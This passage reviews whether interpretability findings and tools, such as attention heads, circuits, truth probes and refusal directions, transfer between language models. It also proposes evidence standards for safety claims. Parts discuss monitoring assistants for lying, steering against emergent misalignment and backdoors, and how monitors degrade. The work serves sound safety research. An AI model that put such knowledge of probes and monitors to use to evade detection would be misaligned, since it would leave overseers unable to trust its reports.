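
The correlations make the agreement on timing look more precise than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, and few of the checkpoints come after step 1,000. The shared onset is still good evidence of developmental correspondence. But Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not disable them, so the study does not establish that the heads have the same function.

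### A procedure for testing replication

A researcher who searches enough heads in a second model will find one that resembles the original. Suppose that an unrelated head has a 5% chance of passing the similarity threshold. If the heads are independent, the best of 8 heads in a layer passes 34% of the time, and the best of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small passes almost every time. The matching rule therefore has to come before the search:

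1. Choose the kind of correspondence the claim needs. Fix the measure, the threshold and the part of the model to search.
2. Estimate what chance would produce, for instance by running the same search on untrained models or by disabling random heads from the same layers.
3. Test retrained copies of the model that differ only in their random seed.
4. Test other sizes from the same family.
5. Test other families.

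The order matters because the later comparisons have to be judged against the variation between seeds. If two runs of one model often rely on different heads, a difference between a Llama and a Qwen model may have nothing to do with the family. Most developers release only one training run of each model, so researchers often have to skip the third step and cannot tell whether a difference between families is larger than the difference between two seeds.

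Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, carried out the seed test on a large scale. They trained 26 transformer designs, the largest of them GPT-2 small, with 50 seeds for most designs and 5 for the largest. For each head in one run, they compared its attention patterns on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match:

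stability = average, over the other runs, of the highest similarity to any head in that layer

In one 8-layer design, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered stability sharply, even though the longest had only 50 tokens. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more stable.

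The perfect score in the first layer is weak evidence that a particular head recurs across models. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another within a single model, so almost any head there would have matched well. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive, so a match there is harder to find and more informative. Within a deep layer, unstable heads also tended to affect the model's output more. Researchers who look for important heads may therefore often pick the ones least likely to recur.

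### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed the "universality" hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. If its strongest form were true, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year.

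Early work on language models was encouraging. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in models of many sizes. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of the Pythia models and found that the circuits developed in fairly similar ways across sizes. However, the Pythia models share a training recipe, so agreement among them is weak evidence about other families.

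Barez and colleagues separate two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that models' internal representations converge on a common form. Weak universality means that similar features, attention patterns and circuits recur, but their details may depend on the model family and the task. If only the weak version is true, even a complete explanation of one model may not apply to another.

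The best-known case for the strong version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models converge on a shared representation of the world even when some learn from text and others from images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers some of the most direct evidence for it. For each word, the paper computes the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words not used in the fitting. Because the method defines the directions by their effect on the output, the similarity extends beyond the activations themselves to how they affect what the models produce.

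A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so two models that differ by a rotation have the same relationships between concepts, even though their raw numbers differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this pattern for small transformers that differ only in their seed. It predicts that findings about activations will carry over better than findings about weights, once researchers correct for the rotation.

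Chance baselines weaken some of the other evidence. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average similarity index of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture and input text, and training made the models less alike. Without this baseline, the paper's score of 0.875 for early layers would look like strong evidence that models learn the same things.

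Researchers disagree about how to correct similarity scores for chance. After one correction, larger models are still more alike than smaller ones in which inputs they place close together, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the highest score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

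Models may also share some parts of a representation but not others. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) breaks the representations of 162 vision models into interpretable dimensions. Many dimensions recurred across models, especially those for conceptual properties of objects. Dimensions specific to one model mostly captured lower-level visual properties, but they contributed as much to that model's overall geometry as the shared dimensions did.

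### Shared information and its causal role

*Convergence Without Understanding* also tested whether models use the information they share. Probes trained to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly were 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers, depending on which questions the test included. The paper concludes that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

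The probes led by only three percentage points, so they may have detected little more than how hard a question looks. Removing that information probably would not change many answers. The 1.5% figure is also fragile, because only five questions were answered correctly by all 14 models in the main comparison. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a transferable probe as proof of a shared mechanism, but it provides little evidence about whether other shared representations have causal effects.

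Some features clearly have similar effects in different models. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one set of features for several language models, then adds the same feature to each model and records which words become more likely. A feature for layers of rock promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma 3 and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. A test that compared only the exact words would have missed this agreement. The feature steered all four models tested, and features for religion and nutrition steered three of them. Features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, steered none. Features for broad topics therefore seem more likely to work the same way across model families, although the steering test covered only 12 features.

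### One task in several families

Circuits are harder to match than features. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library released in July 2026. The researchers used it to extract circuits for the indirect-object task and for completing date ranges from one model in each of six families. Faithfulness was at least 0.91 in all 12 cases when they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, but it ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when they set the outside activations to zero.

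The indirect-object circuit in Gemma 2 2B scored 1.00 on the replacement test and 0.24 on the zeroing test, while the one in Phi-2 scored 0.98 and 1.00. A researcher could report success or failure on Gemma by choosing the test. The low score does not prove that Gemma's circuit is wrong, because zeroing can put a model in a state it never normally reaches. However, the circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random set of components of the same size, so the high score is not convincing evidence that it is right.

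The circuits also looked stable, with an overlap of 0.80 to 0.92 between extractions from different samples of the data. Each circuit contained 70% of the model's components, however, and two random sets of that size would already overlap at

0.7² ÷ (0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.54

The stability is real but smaller than it appears, and it was measured within each model. Seth and colleagues did not match components across families, so the experiment shows that the method runs in six families but not whether those families share a circuit.

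High faithfulness scores would not settle whether two models use the same mechanism. In GPT-2 small, one discovery algorithm produced a circuit for identifying indirect objects that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests, but its 15 most important components included none of the heads in the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had originally described.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares model families more directly. It covers four tasks and three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, disabled each group and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for the indirect-object task, in percentage points.

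| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |

All three models favoured the correct name over the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but they depended on different heads. Disabling random heads from the same layers gave a chance baseline for the effect of disabling heads that attend to the correct name. In OLMoE, the baseline drop averaged only 0.5 points, which confirmed the effect. In OLMo, the baseline drop was about 10 points and varied widely, so it is much less certain that the 17-point drop from disabling the heads that attend to the correct name reflects more than chance.

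Here too, whether OLMoE shares this mechanism with the other two models depends on the measure. Disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name barely affected OLMoE's accuracy, but it cut the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one by about three-quarters.

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same main cause with a similar effect size. This seems too strong. In another of the tasks, where the model has to recall which city a named person lives in, disabling previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. That looks more like agreement than disagreement. The study also has only one training run per model, so some of the differences might have appeared between two seeds of the same model.

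The city task also shows that a matching attention pattern is not enough to establish that two models use the same mechanism. In Pythia, Xu selected five heads that attend to the correct city, although most of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt. Disabling the five heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so their output had apparently been interfering with the answer.

### The same concepts at different depths

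Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 concepts from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as a "for" loop, the study finds the neurons that are active in every prompt containing one. It then removes the neurons that are also active when the word "for" occurs elsewhere, for example in a comment:

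concept fraction = neurons active only for the concept ÷ all neurons active for the concept

The concepts ranked similarly in the two models by this measure, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. These peaks are roughly two-thirds of the way through Qwen and one-fifth of the way through DeepSeek, so the relative depth of the peak in one model would not help locate it in the other.

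The agreement on concepts may partly come from the keywords, which were the same for both models. Wilam finds that the fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is. Running untrained models on the prompts would show how much of the correlation the keywords explain. The causal evidence is also limited to Qwen on Python, where disabling the neurons had a clear and specific effect for four concepts. The study covers only two models, so it is unclear whether a third would produce the same ranking.

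### Patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

A pattern can recur across models and be useful even if the models do not rely on it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data equally well by checking that a string had as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking that they were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. To find out which rule each had learned, the researchers tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested.

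Some models had attention heads that tracked where the nesting breaks. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. This relationship also held among models of the same depth, so it was not just due to one-layer models never learning the rule. Li and colleagues found a similar relationship in 79 models that turn English statements into questions.

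They then forced the heads to spread their attention evenly. In the parentheses models with one kind of nesting head, accuracy on the new strings fell, as expected if the heads carried out the rule. In those with the other kind, accuracy rose, so the heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that the models would follow it. In the question models, forcing even attention made almost no difference.

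The effects of ablation on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effects on new ones, with a correlation of just 0.24. On familiar strings, ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Models may have backup routes that work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, so a head that seems unimportant in the source setting could matter a great deal in the target setting.

These attention patterns would help forecast how a new model from the same population will behave, but they would be a poor basis for changing it. Disabling the second kind of head to suppress the nesting rule would have strengthened the rule. The forecasts also relied on having hundreds of similarly trained models and knowing both candidate rules in advance. Neither condition usually holds for a large commercial model.

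### Which level of description replicates best

So far, broad types of component and their general function replicate best. Previous-token and induction heads recur across seeds, sizes and families. The concepts that models represent also seem to recur fairly well, at least the broad ones, after allowing for a rotation of the representation space. The point in training at which components emerge is consistent within the Pythia family, but few other developers publish the checkpoints needed to test this. Layer position is less consistent, and the particular set of heads that performs a task is the least consistent.

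This ranking partly follows from how broad the descriptions are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) revisits networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. An earlier study had reported that such networks learn entirely different circuits from the same data. The newer paper shows that all the architectures it examined represent the numbers with the same class of geometric shapes, so networks with different circuits can still match at this more general level.

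A broader description is easier to replicate but supports fewer predictions. An engineer who knows that a new model has previous-token heads still cannot predict whether disabling them will lower accuracy by 82 points or raise it by 26 without repeating the ablation on that model. Automated circuit discovery makes this easier, but Trott argues that it does not remove the need for general claims, because researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to make sense of the results. General claims are also needed for closed models, because outsiders cannot run these experiments on them and have to base anything they say about their mechanisms on what other models have in common.

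## Transferring a tool from one model to another

The engineer who wanted to catch an assistant lying could not use the LLaMA-2 truth probe directly, because the two models' activations have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can fit a map that converts one model's activations into the other's, then use it to convert the probe without labelling any examples for the second model.

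### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts, ideally several thousand. They need no labels.
2. Run both models on every prompt and store one vector from each, typically the residual stream at the last token in a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts the target model's vector y from the source model's vector x: y ≈ xW + b.
4. Send the source model's tool through the map.

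Step 3 usually relies on ridge regression, which picks the W and b that minimise

Σ |y − (xW + b)|² + λ|W|²

The second term penalises large entries in W, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, a map between vectors with thousands of dimensions would partly fit noise.

Step 4 is simple for a refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Mapping both averages and subtracting gives

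(μ_harmful W + b) − (μ_harmless W + b) = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) W

The constant b cancels, so the carried direction is the original direction multiplied by W.

Probe weights have to be converted differently from steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) converts steering vectors with the map from source to target, and probes with the map from target to source. Suppose the two models' first coordinates are equal, but the target's second coordinate is always twice the source's. The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (1, 2). A probe with weights (1, 1) adds the source's two coordinates. To get the same sum from the target, it has to halve the second coordinate, so its weights become (1, 0.5). The two conversions give the same direction for every vector only if the map preserves angles, as a rotation does.

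### Measuring recovery

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, from November 2026, is the largest test of this approach. It covers 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Each model served as source and as target for every other, which makes 110 ordered pairs. The researchers carried three tools:

- a refusal direction, which they added to the target's activations to make it refuse harmless requests
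- a correctness direction, which picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question
- a sentiment probe for film reviews.

They mapped the source's activations for the examples that define each tool and rebuilt the tool from the results. Recovery is the share of the target's own effect that the carried tool reproduces:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) ÷ (effect of target's own tool − baseline)

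Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 72% when steered with its own direction, and 37% when steered with a direction transferred from another model. Recovery is then (37 − 2) ÷ (72 − 2) = 50%. This ratio means little if the target model's own direction barely works, so the researchers excluded Mistral 7B as a target for refusal, which left 100 pairs.

The table shows average results for several maps. The correctness columns cover ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The baseline for both is the accuracy of picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. For sentiment, the table gives accuracy. Guessing scores 50%, and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

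| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal: recovery | ARC: recovery | TruthfulQA: recovery | Sentiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions plus prompts like the tool's own | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
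| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The refusal result in the second row used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, but 16 of each also gave 102% recovery. Of the 500 runs with 16 of each, 97% had at least 80% recovery, and the worst had 44%. Random directions in the target recovered about 1%, so the effect depends on the particular direction.

The averages combine very different results for individual targets. With the general map, refusal recovery ranged from 12% for Qwen2.5 7B to 81% for Gemma 2 2B. The 102% figure does not show that carried directions beat native ones, because its confidence interval includes 100% and it applies to one steering strength per target. Recovery was 95% across the full range of strengths, which the researchers tested in one repetition.

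The paper takes the refusal result as evidence that the models share a mechanism. This seems too strong when the map's training data include harmful and harmless prompts. Regression tends to map the source's average activation on harmful prompts to the target's average on those prompts, and likewise for harmless ones. The transferred direction is therefore close to the difference between the target's own two averages. This could happen with any two models that separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in different ways. The 54% from general questions is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because nobody chose those questions for their harmfulness.

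Transferring a refusal direction saves no labelling because it is so easy to rebuild in the target, but transferring the other tools can save some. A correctness direction transferred using 200 unlabelled ARC questions did about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews scored about 4 points below the target's own probe, while one built from 10 labelled reviews scored about 13 points below. In effect, the source model supplies the missing labels. A weak source may supply poor ones. On ARC, the two smallest source models had recoveries from −25% to 89%, depending on the target, while all larger source models reached at least 86%.

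### The coverage score

The mathematics problems failed because a map can only carry directions along which its training data vary. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* turns this into a score. Split the source direction d into components a₁, a₂ and so on, one along each principal axis of the training activations. Let sᵢ be the total squared variation of those activations along axis i. Ridge regression then keeps only a fraction sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + λ) of each component. The coverage score c is the length of what remains divided by the original length:

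c = √(Σ (aᵢ sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + λ))²) ÷ √(Σ aᵢ²)

If d = (0.6, 0.8), λ = 1, and the variation is 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the map keeps 99% of the first component of d and 50% of the second. This leaves (0.594, 0.4) and gives c ≈ 0.72. Adding prompts that vary along the second axis would raise c. Researchers can calculate c without any labels from the target.

The paper also proves a limit on the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own:

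sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The proof assumes that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, apart from random noise, both on the map's training prompts and on the prompts that define the tool. It compares the directions after averaging out the noise. If A is the matrix of that linear function, then

κ = (most that A stretches any direction) ÷ (amount that A stretches d)

so κ is at least 1. With κ = 1, the general map's average coverage for refusal, c = 0.88, allows an error of up to about 28 degrees, and the 0.995 reached with all the harmful and harmless prompts allows about 6. With κ = 2, these limits rise to about 72 and 12 degrees. With κ = 3, the right-hand side for c = 0.88 exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing. If A hardly stretches d at all, even excellent coverage guarantees little. The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. In the example above, if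 the two models share the same axes and scale, the carried direction is about 19 degrees off, while the bound allows 44.

Coverage (c) tracked recovery well across different maps. Refusal runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, compared with 4% for those below 0.8. But among model pairs that all used the general map, coverage had almost no correlation with refusal recovery (−0.05), perhaps because κ differs between pairs. Coverage can therefore indicate whether the prompts are adequate, but not which source model to use.

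The researchers chose a source model by replacing the target's activations with mapped ones on ordinary prompts and measuring how much the target's next-word predictions changed. Using the source that changed these predictions least raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67% with the general map. The best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

Coverage resembles the overlap condition for transporting a result. Data from more mathematics problems cannot determine how a map should treat harmfulness, just as tests on more short prompts cannot show how a probe handles long ones. Data on the right topic does not always provide good coverage either. The general questions included 600 from ARC, but coverage for the ARC direction was only 0.58, because that direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer and the general data contained only questions. Researchers with access to both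 models can usually improve coverage by running more prompts. But good coverage does not show that the models correspond linearly, just as overlap does not show that two settings share the same mechanisms.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found that maps fitted on one subject failed on another in all 20 pairs of models they tested. They measured fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. Maps fitted on questions from a truthfulness test scored about 0.5 on new questions from that test but −3.83 on arithmetic. Maps fitted on arithmetic scored −1.73 on the truthfulness questions. The researchers concluded that the subjects occupy separate parts of activation space.

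All three also worked on *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, which found the same pattern in its 11 models and attributed it to which subjects the fitting data covered. Maps fitted on one of nine subjects had an average R² of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the others. One map fitted on all nine reached 0.47, so a single linear map can work for all of them if its data include them. A map fitted on eight subjects still scored −0.62 on the ninth. The two explanations are compatible, since if subjects occupied separate parts of the space, a map fitted on one would have no data from the part another occupied.

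Coverage could also explain an earlier success. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, both for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a planted behaviour). *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* notes that Oozeer's team trained its maps on data from each task.

A map can be useful for steering without a high R². Armstrong and colleagues found that maps restricted to rotation fitted worse than maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations. But in *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a rotation-based map gave the best steering of the methods compared, scoring on average 5.6 points below the target model's own vectors on the paper's faithfulness score. A vector of the wrong length lowers R², but researchers can adjust a steering vector's strength separately, which may explain some of the difference.

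In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into replies to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the number of such replies by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random vectors of the same length had little effect in three of the four models. Directions transferred from another model family reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of 12 pairs, but in all six a random vector of the same length had at least half as much effect.

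Those six pairs targeted the same three models in which random vectors had otherwise done little. The mapped vectors were therefore probably much longer than the native ones, or Syed applied them more strongly, so that almost any vector of that size would have disrupted the model. Poor coverage in the data used to fit the maps may also have contributed, though this is untested. Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts, apparently using activations from before the fine-tuning, so the maps may have had no data on the change they were meant to transfer.

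Syed suggests that researchers could still use mapped directions to screen other models for misalignment, since the directions separated fine-tuned from original activations with over 70% accuracy in 11 of 12 model pairs. The evidence is weak when Gemma is the target, because the confidence intervals for all three source models ran from 20% or lower up to 97%.

Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) reports that steering with carried directions works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. By contrast, the two smallest targets in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering. The difference might come from the concepts or from the data used to fit the maps. Agarwal's effects also seem small. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that carried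 directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases, the targets' own directions in 68.0% and a baseline in 65.7%, and that the advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant. The recovery formula would give 230% for these figures, which shows that the ratio is misleading when the native effect is tiny.

Other evidence on coverage is mixed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred language-steering vectors between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in a sample of web text, as would be expected if coverage matters. On a Bulgarian–English test, the 2B model's own vector succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 1% for the transferred vector.

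*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred emotion-steering vectors between models using maps fitted on images from outside its emotion datasets. In one set of model pairs, the transferred vectors steered the intended emotions even though their cosine similarity with the target model's own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A limit on the angle therefore does not fully determine how well steering will work.

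Random controls can also support a transfer claim. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens the reasoning of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and mapped it into three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction shortened their output by 30% to 35%, while random directions put through the same maps made it slightly longer. The larger models already answered nearly every test question correctly, so the test could not show whether shorter reasoning would reduce their accuracy on harder problems.

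### Carrying a circuit

To carry a circuit, researchers need a map between components instead of activations. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with an importance score for every attention head and MLP in a small model. A learned matrix turns these scores into a weight m between 0 and 1 for each component of a larger model. They then run the larger model on an altered prompt and blend each component's current activation with one stored from a run on the normal prompt:

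new activation = m × stored activation + (1 − m) × current activation

The matrix is trained to keep the average m low while the blended model gives nearly the same output as on the normal prompt. Training requires many runs of the larger model but doesn't require finding a circuit in it first. A matrix trained on some tasks can predict a circuit for a new task.

The researchers averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. In the transfer from Llama 3 1B to 3B, circuits predicted for a new task averaged 0.44 across six tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for circuits predicted with an untrained matrix. Matching components by relative depth also scored 0.25, so the trained matrix had learned more than their position. But the direct method scored only 0.25 to 0.28 on three of the six tasks, which made it easy to beat.

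The next table covers one multiple-choice task. Shao and colleagues divide the carried circuit's score by the direct circuit's score without subtracting a baseline. The last column uses the recovery formula instead, with the untrained matrix as the baseline.

| Source and target | Untrained matrix | Carried circuit | Direct circuit | Simple ratio | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
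| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The carried circuit did little better than an untrained matrix when recovery was 6%, even though the ratio was 28%. These figures are on the high side because the table uses the best result from several ways of training the matrix. Among the Llama models, the carried circuits scored about the same for every target, but recovery was lower for the 8B model because the direct method worked much better there.

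A more flexible, nonlinear map raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks it was trained on but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on new ones. All the pairs were within one family, so the study provides no evidence that a Llama circuit could be transferred to Qwen.

### Carrying written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because these steps are text, a second model can read them without a map between the two models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had a separate model remove any explicit statement of the answer from one model's reasoning, inserted that reasoning into a second model's, and checked whether the models then gave the same answer.

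Shared reasoning raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66% on 100 medical calculations, and from 54% to 62% on a set of more general tasks. At least three of the five models belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, so agreement might be lower among less closely related models. Even with the stated answer removed, the reasoning may also contain a nearly finished calculation that makes the answer obvious.

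The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B solved 43% of the medical problems with its own reasoning but 24% with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on the medical problems. Its reasoning then raised agreement among the other models from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

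When other models reach the same answer after reading a model's reasoning, their agreement doesn't show that the reasoning describes how the first model reached its answer. If a developer uses a second model to check the reasoning, that model may adopt any mistake in it.

### Access and other limits

The high recovery figures apply to linear directions and one linear probe. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* did not test SAE features or circuits, and did not use the correctness and sentiment tools to steer. It counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". All its models were open, and the two largest ran at reduced numerical precision.

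Fitting a map between models requires the target model's activations, so outsiders generally cannot transfer a tool to a closed model. People with access to the activations can often build the tool directly in the target model, so transfer is most useful when labels are scarce.

Recovery also compares the carried tool with the target's own tool, which may be flawed. A truth probe that tracks compliance with instructions instead of truth could have a recovery of 100% if the target's own probe has the same flaw. The engineer would still have to label some of the assistant's honest and dishonest replies to find out whether the carried probe detects lies.

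## Deciding what safety claim the evidence supports

Suppose the engineer labels some of the assistant's replies and the carried probe scores well on them. Someone then has to describe the result in a sentence that a manager, an auditor or a regulator will rely on. "We monitor the assistant for deception" and "The probe caught 41 of 50 lies that reviewers had found in last month's support chats" could describe the same test, but only the second lets a reader judge how far to trust the probe.

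### A ladder of claims

The table lists claims from narrowest to broadest, with the minimum evidence needed to justify each and the events that should prompt retesting. No standards body has agreed on such a scale. Researchers working on circuits, probes and monitors have been misled when they lacked the checks in the evidence column.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Retest when |
|---|---|---|
| "Works on these prompts in this model" | A successful rerun of the code, a baseline such as random vectors or copies of the model with random weights, and an error range | The weights, the layer or the scoring rule change |
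| "Works on new prompts of this kind" | Prompts that share no source text with the training data; the worst result as well as the average | Prompts differ in length, language or format |
| "Works in other domains" | Whole domains left out of training, including some where the likely shortcut gives the wrong answer; a separate score for each | A new kind of input or misuse appears |
| "Works in deployment" | Labelled examples from real use, scored at the alarm threshold that operators will apply | The traffic, system prompt or tools change, the developer updates the model, or users learn to evade the tool |
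| "Works across this model family" | Tests on several sizes and versions, and on repeated training runs where they exist | The developer releases a new size or changes the training recipe |
| "Works across model families" | The same test in several families, with a result for each model, and a reason to expect the same in untested ones | A new architecture or training method appears |

The order is only a rough guide, because inputs and models vary separately. If a refusal direction works in ten models but has been tested only on single English requests, the evidence supports the claim that it works across model families on such requests, but not a claim about deployment in any of the ten. Researchers should also state whether they froze the tool, mapped it from another model or refitted it.

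Nobody can test every model family, so a claim about all of them always goes beyond the data. A team can avoid overclaiming by reporting only what it found, as in "worked in nine of the 11 models we tested".

A claim should also include a date and a model version, because a probe's detection rate can halve between two releases of the same model, as Shire and Kim found.

### The mechanistic-validity checklist

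One published attempt to set such standards comes from the Mechanistic Validity project, whose page *External Validity — Formal Specification* dates from May 2026. It borrows from pharmacology and treats an intervention on a model much like a dose of a drug. It has six criteria:

| Criterion | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| E1: The intervention reaches its target | It changes the target's activation over five times as much as a neighbouring component's |
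| E2: The effect grows with the dose | Researchers test at least five strengths, and the effect rises steadily (R² above 0.8) |
| E3: The effect is selective | It is more than three times as large on the task as on a different task |
| E4: The effect is large | It recovers at least 70% of the behaviour on new prompts and is at least one standard deviation above the average for random sets of components |
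| E5: The effect is robust | It shrinks by at most 30% across two or more prompt variants, and appears in another model of the same family |
| E6: The mechanism appears in another family | It matches by a rule that the researchers stated in advance |

The criteria on dose and selectivity address real gaps. According to the project, most papers report only one intervention strength, and many treat the lack of reported side effects as evidence that there are none, without measuring effects on other tasks. The project also recommends wording for incomplete evidence, such as "Robust in GPT-2; cross-family transfer not tested".

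The pass marks are proposals, and the project offers no evidence that tools that meet them are safer to rely on. A probe whose detection rate fell by 30%, from 95% to 66.5%, would still meet the robustness limit, although its miss rate would have risen from 5% to 33.5%. The standard-deviation rule is also lenient, because about one random set in six would pass it if the effects of random sets follow a bell curve.

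The checklist suggests an overlap of at least 0.4 between the two families' sets of components. Two random circuits that each contain 70% of a model's components overlap at 0.54. But in the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, repeated extractions of the same circuit had an edge overlap of only 0.39. A fixed threshold can therefore accept random circuits and reject repeated extractions of the same circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* partly fixes this by asking researchers to state the match they would expect by chance. It also sets a different threshold for the cosine similarity of weights (0.7 instead of 0.6), which suggests the numbers are still provisional.

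The checklist rates two well-known circuits. It lists the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small as partly robust to template changes, untested at other model sizes and unsupported in other model families. The rating for size was already out of date when the page appeared, because Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had reported in 2023 that the circuit largely reproduces in GPT-2 medium.

Whether such a circuit passes the robustness test depends on which prompt variants are used. In Rai and colleagues' experiments on Llama, the two-name circuit's faithfulness fell from 90% to 83% when they added a filler sentence (a relative loss of 8%) and to 57% when they used three names (a relative loss of 37%). The test limits only losses in faithfulness, so the GPT-2 circuit would pass with 259% faithfulness on prompts with three Marys, even though it no longer matched the model.

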